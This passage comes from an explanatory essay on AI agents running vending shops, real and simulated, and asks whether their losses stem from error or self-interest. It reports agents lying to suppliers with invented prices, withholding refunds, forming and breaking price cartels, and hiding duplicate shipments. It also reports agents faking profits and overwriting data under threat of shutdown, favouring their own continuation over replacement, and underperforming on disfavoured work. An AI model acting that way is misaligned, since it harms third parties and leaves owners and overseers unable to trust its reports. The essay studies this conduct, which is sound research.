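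This is good evidence that the agent knew its reply was false, but the evidence about its motive is weaker. The agent's stated reason was that the user was persistent and wanted the content, and it repeatedly considered whether its rules allowed an invented answer. It did not mention the shop's profits or any benefit to itself. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what actually produced the answer, so the agent could still have had a selfish motive.

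Andon Labs told its reasoning models to summarize their reasoning, because some would otherwise show only their actions. It expected that a more capable model could keep its real motives out of the summary. Its automatic monitors read short stretches of messages and often could not tell whether an agent's statement was true.

Andon Labs published the conversation about the Amazon script without the agent's reasoning. Backlund's threat may have given the agent a selfish reason not to confess. But the threat can't explain why the agent invented the script, because Backlund made it only after the agent had described the script in detail.

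These inventions resemble Claudius's discounts. The agent knew something was wrong with what it was doing, gained nothing, and acted because someone asked. They count as incompetence losses if eagerness to please counts as incompetence, although forging a report is a more serious failing in a manager than discounting a snack.

### Lies told for profit

The lies that Andon Labs found in its 2026 simulations brought in money. According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. In fact it had bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. On a can of cola that costs $1.00 and sells for $2.50, that cut would raise the profit from $1.50 to $1.90. Opus 4.6 also cited rival quotes of 50 to 80 cents for crisps, but no such quotes appeared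 in the simulation's data.

Models often recall prices incorrectly, so a wrong figure in an email isn't enough to show that an agent lied. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

On day 200 of a run in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 sent a new supplier a list of prices that it said its previous distributor had charged for months. It had dealt with that distributor for only about three weeks, and every price on the list was between 78% and 80% of what it had paid. A buyer with a poor memory would have got some prices too high and others too low, so the nearly constant discount suggests that Opus 5.5 calculated the false prices.

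In its reasoning, Opus 5.5 estimated that it had been paying 1.2 times a benchmark price and decided to ask for 0.95 times the benchmark, or about 79% of that estimate. An honest buyer could make the same calculation and ask for that price. The lie came in the email, where Opus 5.5 presented its target as a price it had already been getting, so someone who read only the reasoning might have missed it.

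In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00. The new supplier matched the false price, which saved the owner 35 cents a can, or $350 on a thousand cans. xAI's Grok 4.7 made a similar false claim over a smaller amount. It asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 to match $2.45, then told another supplier that its wholesaler was charging $2.45.

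Andon Labs' test for lying can mistake an error for a lie, because a model may not use a true figure that is in its context window. Agents in the original Vending-Bench, for example, overlooked delivery emails in their inboxes. The test would also miss a lie about a price that compaction had already removed from the window. The Opus 5.5 cases are convincing because the false numbers were so close to numbers the agent had just worked out or asked for.

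### Withheld refunds

Opus 4.6 told a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Its successor, Opus 4.7, received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none, Andon Labs reported.

Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 over six games in the Arena, the version of the simulation in which several agents compete at one location. TechRepublic reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in the same games and still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, because there was no clear penalty. The simulation charges the agent's account for the text it writes, so saving tokens is not evidence of laziness here.

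If both models received similar requests, Opus 5 gained only about $108 a game by treating its customers badly, roughly 1% of what either model earned in a solo year.

A real shop might not have gained even that. If a customer complains to the card company, the shop can lose the payment and pay a fee as well. Withholding a refund of *r* then saves money only when

*r* > *q* × (*r* + *f*)

where *q* is the share of refused customers who complain successfully and *f* is the fee. For a $2.50 drink and an invented fee of $15, the shop loses money once more than one refused customer in seven complains.

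### Cartels

In the Arena, each agent runs its own machine and can email and trade with the others, but Andon Labs scores them separately. Customers almost always buy from the cheapest machine, so the agents have equally strong reasons to undercut one another and to agree not to. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is a cartel, and in the United States the Sherman Act prohibits it.

Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Suppose the machines' owners pay $1.00 for a can of cola and a price war has driven the retail price down to $1.20. Customers buy 20 cans a day, so each of the four machines sells five and makes a profit of $1.00. If all four charge $2.50 and customers then buy only 12 cans, each machine sells three and makes a profit of $4.50. Together, the four owners gain $14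 a day, while customers pay $15.60 more for the 12 cans and buy eight fewer.

Claude Opus 4.8 also joined cartels, though less often than earlier Claude models. It considered whether this was collusion that another agent might report through the Arena's tool for reporting unfair behaviour. It decided that the rules did not forbid it and raised its main drink prices by about 34%, Andon Labs reported. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they returned to lower prices.

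Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 proposed every cartel in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted some proposals and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Because five games are few, Andon Labs ran more tests in its internal business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. These samples are still small, and if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

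Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and more than twice as large a share of them concerned coordination, so it sent roughly twelve times as many coordination emails, or more. Part of the difference between the models may be that Fable 5 had more chances to make a deal because it talked to its competitors more.

Early in one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered offering a competitor a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Ignorance of the law therefore can't explain this conduct, at least in that run.

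### Broken agreements

Once the agents have agreed on a price, each can gain by secretly undercutting it. In the cola example, an agent that drops its price to $2.45 while the others stay at $2.50 sells all 12 cans and makes $17.40 that day instead of $4.50. If the others respond with a price war the next day, it then makes $3.50 a day less than under the cartel, which wipes out the extra $12.90 within four days. Cheating is therefore profitable only if the year is almost over or the other agents are slow to notice.

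Opus 5 broke 11 such truces across its Arena runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It once recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later moved toward similar schemes, such as dividing up products. Vending Times (2026) reports that Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. The magazine also says Opus 5 had the highest balance in the competition, $11,182, but that was its solo score, and Sol won the Arena.

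The counts depend partly on how many deals each agent made, since an agent that refuses every cartel has none to break. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games. Breaking a price-fixing agreement lowers prices, so customers benefited when it cheated. The owners of the machines that kept to the agreements lost out, and Opus 5's own owner may have too if the cheating set off price wars.

### GPT-5.5's clean win

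GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena without lying to suppliers, and it refunded every customer who asked. It also finished ahead of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in later games. Andon Labs reported that it took some part in price cartels in the first test, but it turned down every invitation to join one in the five games with Fable 5.

An owner could therefore have earned more from an agent that cheated less. This does not show that honesty itself is profitable, because GPT-5.5 may have been better at stocking its machine, and Opus 4.8, the most honest of that spring's Claude models, lost large sums to fraudulent wholesalers. In the solo simulation, GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than GPT-6 Sol, which lied. Lying to a supplier can save a lot, as when Opus 5.5 got 35 cents a can, but Opus 5.5 finished more than $6,000 behind Astra on average, so lying did not make up for its other weaknesses.

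### The models of September 2026

In September, Andon Labs ran Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 against one another in four Arena games. GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, ahead of Opus 5.5 at $8,094 and Grok 4.7 at $7,930. None of them formed a cartel, though Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times.

But all three lied to suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen do so. The table lists the main findings about each model, roughly in order of testing.

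| Model | Lied to suppliers | Price-fixing | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Organised a cartel of four | Falsely told a customer it had processed a refund |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Paid no refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | None found | Some at first, none in later games | Paid every refund |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None found | Yes, less often | Threatened rivals with price wars |
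| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Proposed every cartel in five games | Planned to make a rival depend on it for stock |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | In all six games | Broke 11 truces |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | None | Refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | None | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | Yes | None | Hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |

When suppliers sent the same order twice, Grok 4.7 kept quiet about it and wrote this practice into its notes as a policy. The silence therefore cannot have been just an oversight. GPT-6 Sol also kept selling stock that it had promised to withdraw.

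Among the Claude models, Opus 4.8 had largely stopped lying, but Fable 5 started again. Opus 5.5 stopped taking part in cartels but still invented quotes. A model's good behaviour in one of these tests is therefore a poor guide to how its successor will behave.

### Who gained and who paid

The money from the false quotes, unpaid refunds and cartels went to the business the agent was running. Suppliers received less for their goods, and customers paid more or did not get their money back. The agent's score was the business's bank balance, so even if the agent wanted a high score for its own sake, it could raise it only by making the owner richer.

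The false statements and price-fixing harmed third parties, and the agents often knew that this was misconduct. These were not self-interest losses, though, because the owner lost nothing and the agents took nothing. In much the same way, a shop manager who waters down the wine and puts all the proceeds in the till cheats the customers but doesn't steal from the owner.

The owner could still lose later if a court fined the business or suppliers stopped dealing with it. Each machine gained $3.50 a day from the cola cartel, or about $1,280 a year. If the owner faced a 2% chance of a $100,000 fine, the expected cost would be $2,000, and the cartel would be a bad deal for her. That would be an agency loss caused by an agent misjudging a risk on the owner's behalf. The simulation did not charge the agents for that risk.

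An agent may also do more harm when the owner's business is failing. In *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), simulated companies run by AI agents often went bankrupt, and the pressure to recover the companies' losses could change which tools the agents chose. The available options were often harmful, such as dark-web activity.

### "Whatever it takes"

One objection is that Andon Labs asked for this behaviour. According to Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Opus 4.6 was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Andon Labs' published prompt also says the agent will be judged only on its balance at the end of the year. An agent that lies under these instructions may be no more dishonest than someone who bluffs in Diplomacy, a board game in which players routinely betray one another.

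The comparison with Diplomacy is weaker than it looks, because Diplomacy players agree to a game that involves lying and the simulated suppliers and customers had made no such agreement. Most people whose employer tells them to "do whatever it takes" do not take it as permission to break the law, and a careful manager would ask. These agents had nobody to ask, because they had been told in their instructions that the company would give them no further help.

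The goal of earning as much as possible may have encouraged misconduct, but it did not force it. In the same simulation and with the same goal, GPT-5.5 paid its refunds and Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices.

Andon Labs could test the objection by running the same model with and without the phrase, or with an added sentence that requires it to obey the law. The sham trades in *CoffeeBench* suggest that such a sentence would help only partly, because a warning stopped the trades but not the pursuit of revenue.

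If the objection is right, the agents were obeying the owner too literally, which strengthens the case that they were not serving themselves. The owner is then partly to blame for setting a goal without limits. Hendry had listed specifying objectives as a source of trouble even with perfectly honest agents.

### Fear of punishment

Some agents refused to cheat because they thought it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, turned down collusion, saying that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. When Opus 4.8 refused, it usually seemed worried about the consequences, such as a penalty programmed into the simulation. Both kinds of refusal look the same in the accounts, but an agent that refuses because it fears the consequences may cheat as soon as it thinks nobody will notice.

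Fable 5's refusals were harder to explain. It lied and fixed prices, yet it would not commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculated that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it does. Fable 5 may instead have learned to treat insurance fraud as an obvious crime, whereas a friendly email about prices looks like ordinary business. Andon Labs could test these explanations by rerunning the games with insurance fraud made undetectable or price-fixing made easy to detect.

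If fear of detection restrains an agent, supervision should reduce its misconduct. It would help less with an agent that is merely forgetful, as Mona probably was.

### Agents that know it is a simulation

The agents' reasoning also often identified the customers as simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist, told Sky News that models now have a good grasp of what they are and of when someone is testing them. He thought it would be much harder to get publicly released models to scheme in this way, because developers train and test them further before release. If so, the simulated cartels are weak evidence of how agents would behave in a real shop.

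However, Fable 5 had written that price-fixing was wrong even in a simulation, so it did not consistently treat the unreal setting as an excuse. In its published constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested, and says it is prudent to act as if the consequences may be real. By that standard, the cartels were a failure even if the agents were certain that nobody would suffer.

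Models can also behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the top of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The researcher called the work very tentative, and it covered one task, but a model like Fable 5.2 could look more honest in a simulation than it would be in a shop.

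An agent that thinks its customers are imaginary has less reason to pay them, while an agent that thinks someone is grading its conduct has more reason to. Vending-Bench 2 could encourage either belief, because its customers are imaginary and an examiner reads the transcripts.

Anthropic's own tests do not settle which effect is larger. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. The company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

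A real shop with real suppliers would be a better test of an agent's honesty, but so far there is little evidence from such shops. In the 2025 office shops, Andon Labs found that the agents made things up to please customers and almost never lied for profit, but those models were older and talked mostly to customers. Mona emailed real Stockholm regulators in two employees' names while trying to get the café's paperwork done.

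## What the record can show about self-interest

Nobody running these shops, real or simulated, has reported a clear case of an AI agent enriching itself at its owner's expense. The agents lost money by mispricing goods, forgetting orders and giving in to customers. This record supports the view that an owner who hands a business to an AI should worry more about its errors than its greed. However, the agents had almost nothing of their own to gain, and it is debatable whether an agent that knowingly gives the owner's money to customers is making an error.

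### The case for error

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a human agent's duty of loyalty requires all the benefits of the agent's work to go to the person they work for. No shopkeeper agent seems to have kept anything for itself. Customers got the discounts and the cheap tungsten cubes, and a fraudulent wholesaler got $9,000 for a membership. When agents cheated on purpose, by fixing prices or withholding refunds, the owner's business kept the proceeds.

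Remedies that work on errors also reduced the losses. In Project Vend, showing Claudius its costs and making it check them helped more than putting it under a demanding boss. The agent that held the Happy Hour cancelled its $1 orders after a customer asked whether they made sense, and it itself reported the bill to the owner.

A shortfall can also happen without a motive. The program Shi and colleagues wrote for AutoVend follows fixed rules and has no interests, yet it made over a third less profit than GPT-6.1 Sol.

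Andon Labs also looked directly for selfishness in the agents running its seven office machines. The agents tried to enter new markets and win more customers, as any ambitious shopkeeper would. None tried to collect sensitive information about customers, and none refused maintenance or a shutdown. The company also gave the agents notes, told them that nobody else could read these, and then read them. Its report describes no secret plans.

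### A shop with nothing to take

The absence of self-dealing is weak evidence of loyalty when an agent has little opportunity for it. Claudius had no wage or account of its own, and the only misfortune Anthropic warned it of was bankruptcy, which would have hurt the people behind the shop just as much. In a shop like that, or in a simulation scored on the owner's bank balance, an agent that wanted to get rich, score highly or just stay in operation would have acted much like a loyal one.

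*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* lists three conditions under which scheming is a rational choice for an agent: a goal that may conflict with the owner's, private information about its own actions, and awareness of oversight. The shopkeepers lacked a conflicting goal, though they often had private information, because nobody read everything they wrote, and some recognised that someone was testing them.

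A calculation with invented probabilities shows how little their clean record proves. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 20% chance that her agent is selfish, meaning that it would take her money if it could, and an 80% chance that it is loyal but clumsy. After a month, her books show some sales below cost and no theft. To update her opinion, she uses Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × P(record if selfish) / P(record if loyal)

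The fraction is the likelihood ratio. In a shop with nothing to take, a selfish agent might leave this record 90% of the time and a loyal one 95%. The odds that the agent is selfish start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and fall to 0.25 × 0.90 / 0.95, which is about 0.24. The month's record therefore lowers her estimate of the chance that the agent is selfish only from 20% to about 19%.

Now suppose the agent has its own account and can move money into it without anyone checking. A selfish agent leaves the account empty in 30% of months, and a loyal one does so in 95%, since it occasionally pays money into the account by mistake. If the account is empty at the end of the month, the odds that the agent is selfish fall to 0.25 × 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.08, which is a 7% chance. If there is money in it, the odds rise to 0.25 × 0.70 / 0.05, or 3.5, which is a 78% chance.

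The owner would need about 21 clean months in the first shop to learn as much as from one clean month in the second. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the months as independent, and the same model working from the same instructions will tend to repeat itself.

The 30% figure matters most. A patient thief who expected an audit might leave the account alone for a year. If a selfish agent behaved well 90% of the time, we would learn no more from the second shop than from the first.

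The calculation is no reason to suspect the agents either. An owner who began with a suspicion of 20%, or of 1%, should end with about the same one. The shops can't do much to correct a starting opinion, and correcting it requires tests in which the agent does have something to gain.

### An experiment that would separate the two

A fair test would change only who gains from a bad decision. Suppose one wholesaler sells cola at $1.00 a can and another sells the same cola at $1.20, with a 10-cent rebate. The rebate goes to the owner in one version of the simulation and to the agent's own account in the other. The cheaper wholesaler is better for the owner in both versions, so a loyal and careful agent would always buy there.

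A confused agent would buy the expensive cola about equally often in both versions, or slightly more often when the owner gets the rebate, since the cola then costs her only $1.10 after the rebate. A selfish agent would buy it more often when it gets the rebate itself. On 1,000 cans it would collect $100 and cost the owner $200. The difference in losses between the versions measures the loss from self-interest, and the loss common to both is error.

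If an agent makes the wrong choice 10% of the time through error, and self-interest would raise that to 20%, researchers need roughly 200 purchases in each version of the experiment to detect the difference reliably. They would need more if choices in the same run tend to be alike. They should also run some versions in which the agent has reason to think nobody reads the purchase records, because some models behave better when they suspect a test. The instructions should not tell the agent to enlarge its own account, because the experiment would then measure only obedience.

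Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and found that each had consistent preferences. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Language models acting as blind judges preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models could do better when told to. A model's stated preference for money would therefore be poor evidence that money tempts it.

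Models in the same study did worse work when success would fund something harmful. That work won 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor. An employee who deliberately works slowly on a job he disapproves of costs his employer money without gaining anything or making a mistake. Shopkeeper agents could lose an owner money in the same way, though nobody has reported one doing so.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) argues that a promise in a prompt is not an incentive unless it depends on verified results and changes what the agent can do. In 240 runs with two models, persuasive wording about incentives had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agent more resources for hard tasks raised its success rate on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. That suggests rewarding the agent with computing power. But an agent might take a rebate to buy more computing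 power and use it to run the shop better, out of misguided loyalty to the owner. The account should instead pay for something of no use to the owner, such as keeping the agent running after she has closed the shop.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent with a real stake of this kind. It holds its own money and pays for its own model, tools and servers, and it can continue only as long as

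expected revenue ≥ operating cost

Andon Market would have failed this test, because the model cost more than the shop's total sales. Luna did not have to pay for itself, but an agent that had to and could not would have a reason to skim from its owner.

### Studies that gave the agent a stake

No one seems to have run the rebate experiment in a shop, but several studies have given an AI agent something to gain or lose by failing the party it works for. In those studies, rewards have had less effect than threats.

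*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing a bribe. The agent played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated a figure in a client's accounts, such as the allowance for customers who won't pay. In one case, the client had recorded $850,000 and the audit team expected at least $1.9 million. Someone then told the agent that its estimate was too high or too low, without giving any new evidence. In some versions, the audit partner also offered a career benefit, or the client's finance chief raised the possibility of a job.

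Across twelve model settings, the agents changed their estimates less when they were offered a career benefit, and they described the offer as a threat to their independence. This is some evidence of loyalty, since a selfish agent would have given way more often. But auditing has well-known rules about such offers, so a model may recognise one as easily as it would in a textbook exam question. A wholesaler's friendly rebate looks much less like a bribe. A language model also has no career, and Wang acknowledges that it has nothing to gain or lose.

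In Malenfant (2026), *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, the stake is a score. Each agent can either earn a small reward from its own job or pay to discover a danger facing a colleague. The shop equivalent would be an assistant who can keep serving for commission or stop to warn a colleague that a batch has spoiled. The agent's own job pays 0.35, checking costs *k*, and the team's success is worth 1 in total, of which the agent receives a share α. Checking is in the agent's own interest only when

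α > 0.35 + *k*

With a checking cost of 0.10, for example, the agent benefits from checking only if it receives more than 45% of the team's reward. Below that share, checking still benefits the team but leaves the agent worse off.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the formula almost exactly. It never checked just below the threshold and always checked just above it. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own score, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Both Claude models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they understood them. Their explanations sometimes acknowledged the lower score and put the colleague's safety first.

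Sol therefore behaved like the manager in Jensen and Meckling's theory, while Fable 5 mostly did not. But the game had assigned the score as the objective, so pursuing it may be obedience more than greed. Fable 5's generosity also depended on the set-up. In a freer version of the game, it checked in 55.6% of cases when checking didn't lower its score, but in only 5.6% when checking lowered it by 0.15, even though the pair still did better if both checked.

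Threats to an agent's existence have produced the clearest misconduct against an owner. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models calculate a company's annual results and report them to its board. They told each agent that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal and that perhaps nobody was fully monitoring it. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three.

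All 40 reports on the profitable years were accurate. Of the 60 on the loss-making years, 31 invented a profit, and in 23 cases the agent also overwrote the company's raw data. Three of the four models kept denying what they had done when the researchers showed them the evidence. Incompetence is a poor explanation, because the arithmetic was no harder for the loss-making years. A board that believed the false reports might keep a failing business open, and the agent would then stay in use.

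But loss years also mean bad news for the board, and an agent that dislikes giving bad news would fake those years with or without a threat. Repeating the loss years without the threat would separate a wish to survive from a wish to please the board. With five runs for each model, the rates for individual models are rough.

The same researchers gave 20 models 1,000 written dilemmas in which the safe choice might lead to the agent's shutdown. They asked each model for one thought to show users and another to hide from them. GPT-5-Chat picked the harmful option in 0.9% of the public thoughts and 92.7% of the hidden ones. Asking for a hidden thought invites a model to write a character with something to hide, so the hidden rate is probably higher than the rate at which the model would choose harm in a job.

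Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, used a design similar to that of the rebate experiment. They gave each model the performance figures for two AI systems, the newer one slightly better, and asked whether to switch. The model answered once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new system that would replace it. Its answer should not have changed, because the figures were the same both times.

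In 13 of the 23 models, the answer changed in more than 40% of cases, always in favour of the system the model was playing. As the old system, models invented costs of switching that they dismissed when they played the new one. When the researchers asked some models to judge as outsiders, their answers usually matched those of the new system, so the old system's answers were the biased ones. Telling one model to put the company ahead of its personal interests cut the rate at which its answer changed from 76.6% to 48.3%. Ordering it to accept replacement lowered the rate only to 32%.

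These models may have been arguing for an assigned part, as a lawyer argues for a client, with no wish to survive. Either way, the owner would be left with the inferior system. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran Claudius during part of the profitable second phase, had the lowest rate, 3.5%. It agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores, so it may have been going along with the question more than weighing the evidence. Such deference would resemble the compliance that cost Claudius money.

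Two other studies point the same way but are harder to apply to a shop. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), risks to an agent's survival affected whether it followed an instruction to fetch treasure. GPT-4o also attacked other agents in 83.3% of cases when survival was at stake, but in 16.7% when the researchers presented the same situation as a game. The paper describes this as a possible survival instinct, though the model may have been following the tone of the story. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure to survive economically, by nearly 15 percentage points on average. Those choices hurt the public more than the owner. Under pressure, the leading models also mentioned the harm less often in their reasoning, which makes written reasoning a less reliable guide to what an agent knew.

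Most shopkeepers in these trials faced no threat of dismissal. In the studies that added one, agents deceived the people they worked for. An owner who warns an agent that it will lose its job if the shop loses money could therefore lead it to report false profits instead of recording its losses honestly.

### Eagerness to please: a mistake or a second master

Anthropic suspected that many of Claudius's problems came from its training to be helpful. The agents made business decisions from the perspective of "a friend who just wants to be nice" instead of on market principles. A friend who gives a customer a discount may know what it costs and care more about the customer than the shop.

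Economists have a theory for agents with divided loyalties. In "Common Agency" (1986), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed an agent whose choices affect several principals, each of whom independently offers payments to influence it. An insurance broker who earns commission from several insurers is in this position. In the simplest version, the agent chooses whatever gives it the largest value of

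payment from principal 1 + payment from principal 2 − cost to the agent

The competing offers usually leave the principals worse off as a group than one contract they had all agreed on.

Training may have left the agent acting as if it gained from a customer's approval, even though the customer pays it nothing. Let *w* be the weight the agent puts on a dollar for the customer and 1 − *w* the weight it puts on a dollar for the owner. A 75-cent discount on a snack that the customer would have bought anyway moves 75 cents from the owner to the customer, so the agent grants it whenever *w* is above one half. Telling the agent what the snack cost doesn't change *w*, so discounts caused by divided loyalty should continue once the agent knows the loss, while those caused by ignorance should stop.

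The evidence from the shops about self-interest is mixed. The Happy Hour agent stopped once it had added up its losses, as a loyal agent would if it hadn't known about them. But Claudius went back to discounts it had agreed made little sense, and other office agents gave discounts that Andon Labs had forbidden.

Forgetting could explain some of the relapses. A cleaner test would have the checkout display the loss on each sale, for example "this sale loses 15 cents", and make the agent confirm the sale. An agent that confirmed it could not have forgotten the loss. No such test appears in the shop studies. The second phase was similar in that Claudius could always see its costs, and many requests for leniency still went to its boss for approval.

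Tests outside the shops suggest that divided loyalty is a common weakness. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models that dealt with outsiders on a client's behalf. In one illustration, an agent selling a used car reveals that the owner would take $12,000, then agrees to $11,500 when the buyer threatens to leave. Li and Shi attribute this weakness to training that makes a model defer to whoever is speaking to it. Nine of the models failed their clients in at most a fifth of cases. Three failed them in more than half, but mainly by refusing the client's own reasonable requests. Li and Shi found no method that made agents better at keeping secrets without also making them refuse more. An AI shopkeeper made firmer with customers might therefore also refuse refunds they deserve.

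Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, point out that training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest does not teach it to protect the interests of the party it represents. They trained small models against an opponent that tried to extract information and mislead them. The models then leaked information 31 to 44 percentage points less often in short exchanges, and their decisions became up to 29 points more accurate. This suggests that loyalty is a skill an agent can learn, which favours attributing the discounts to incompetence. But training can also change a model's aims, so the result is compatible with divided loyalty too.

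One reply is that the agent sought no private benefit. The broker in the economic theory keeps a commission, whereas Claudius gained nothing it could keep or spend by pleasing customers. It also did not favour particular customers, as a manager might favour relatives. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, including some with no evident purpose and one that led them to disclose 124 email records. An agent that obeys whoever is speaking is failing to keep track of whom it works for, more than it is serving someone else.

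That reply answers the charge of self-interest, but it does not make every discount a mistake. According to *AI Agents and the Law*, an agent breaches its duty of loyalty if it deprives its principal of a benefit by putting its own values above the principal's, even if it doesn't profit. Jensen's generous manager, who gives away his employer's bread, fails the same test. If the agent did not know what a discount cost, the loss came from ordinary incompetence, but if it knew and gave the discount anyway, it was disloyal without being selfish, and a share of the profits would not have fixed that.

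Wang's audit experiment suggests that owners can influence this. The agents gave way to colleagues and to a reviewer from another firm but mostly resisted the client's finance chief, who had an interest in the answer. Auditors are expected to doubt their clients, whereas shopkeeping agents are usually told to please their customers. An owner could try telling her agent that customers will bargain, exaggerate and sometimes lie.

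The amount of money that depends on the label varies from shop to shop. Careless pricing probably caused most of Claudius's first-month loss, while nearly all of the newsroom's loss came from giving things away.

### Limits common to the studies

Nobody has had people run the same real shops as the AI agents over the same months. The only human result comes from Backlund and Petersson's simulation, where the participant had no more chance to steal than the models did. In a real shop, a person can eat the stock, leave early or pay a friend's invoice. Without figures for these losses, an owner can't tell whether an honest but clumsy agent is a better bargain than a person. An AI that loses $300 a month through mistakes costs her the same as a manager who loses $150 through mistakes and steals another $150.

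The number of shops is also small. Even if Andon Labs was right that none of its seven office machines had a selfish agent, the true rate could still be as high as 35% at the usual 95% confidence level, because at that rate all seven shops would be free of selfish agents about 5% of the time. The shops also shared an operator, much of their software and some of their models, so they amount to fewer than seven independent trials.

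The unusually hostile customers inflated the losses from the agents' eagerness to please, but they seldom tested the agents' honesty. Most of the tricks that Andon Labs and Anthropic described were attempts to get something out of the shop. Offering an agent a private reward for making a deal that was bad for the shop would have tested its honesty better.

The companies that published the results have commercial interests in them. Anthropic sells the model that ran its shop, and it wrote that most of the failures had "clear paths to improvement". A seller can admit to bad tools and over-helpful training more easily than to a disloyal model. Andon Labs has the opposite incentive. It says its mission is to expose safety problems, and a scheming shopkeeper would have been its most striking discovery. Its failure to find one therefore deserves more weight than Anthropic's, although Andon Labs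 chose which conversations to print.

Shi and colleagues, like Anthropic and Andon Labs, found large losses from ordinary mistakes. The evidence that agents in the real shops didn't act selfishly comes only from the two companies, and outsiders could check it only if the companies published the agents' complete logs, including the private notes.
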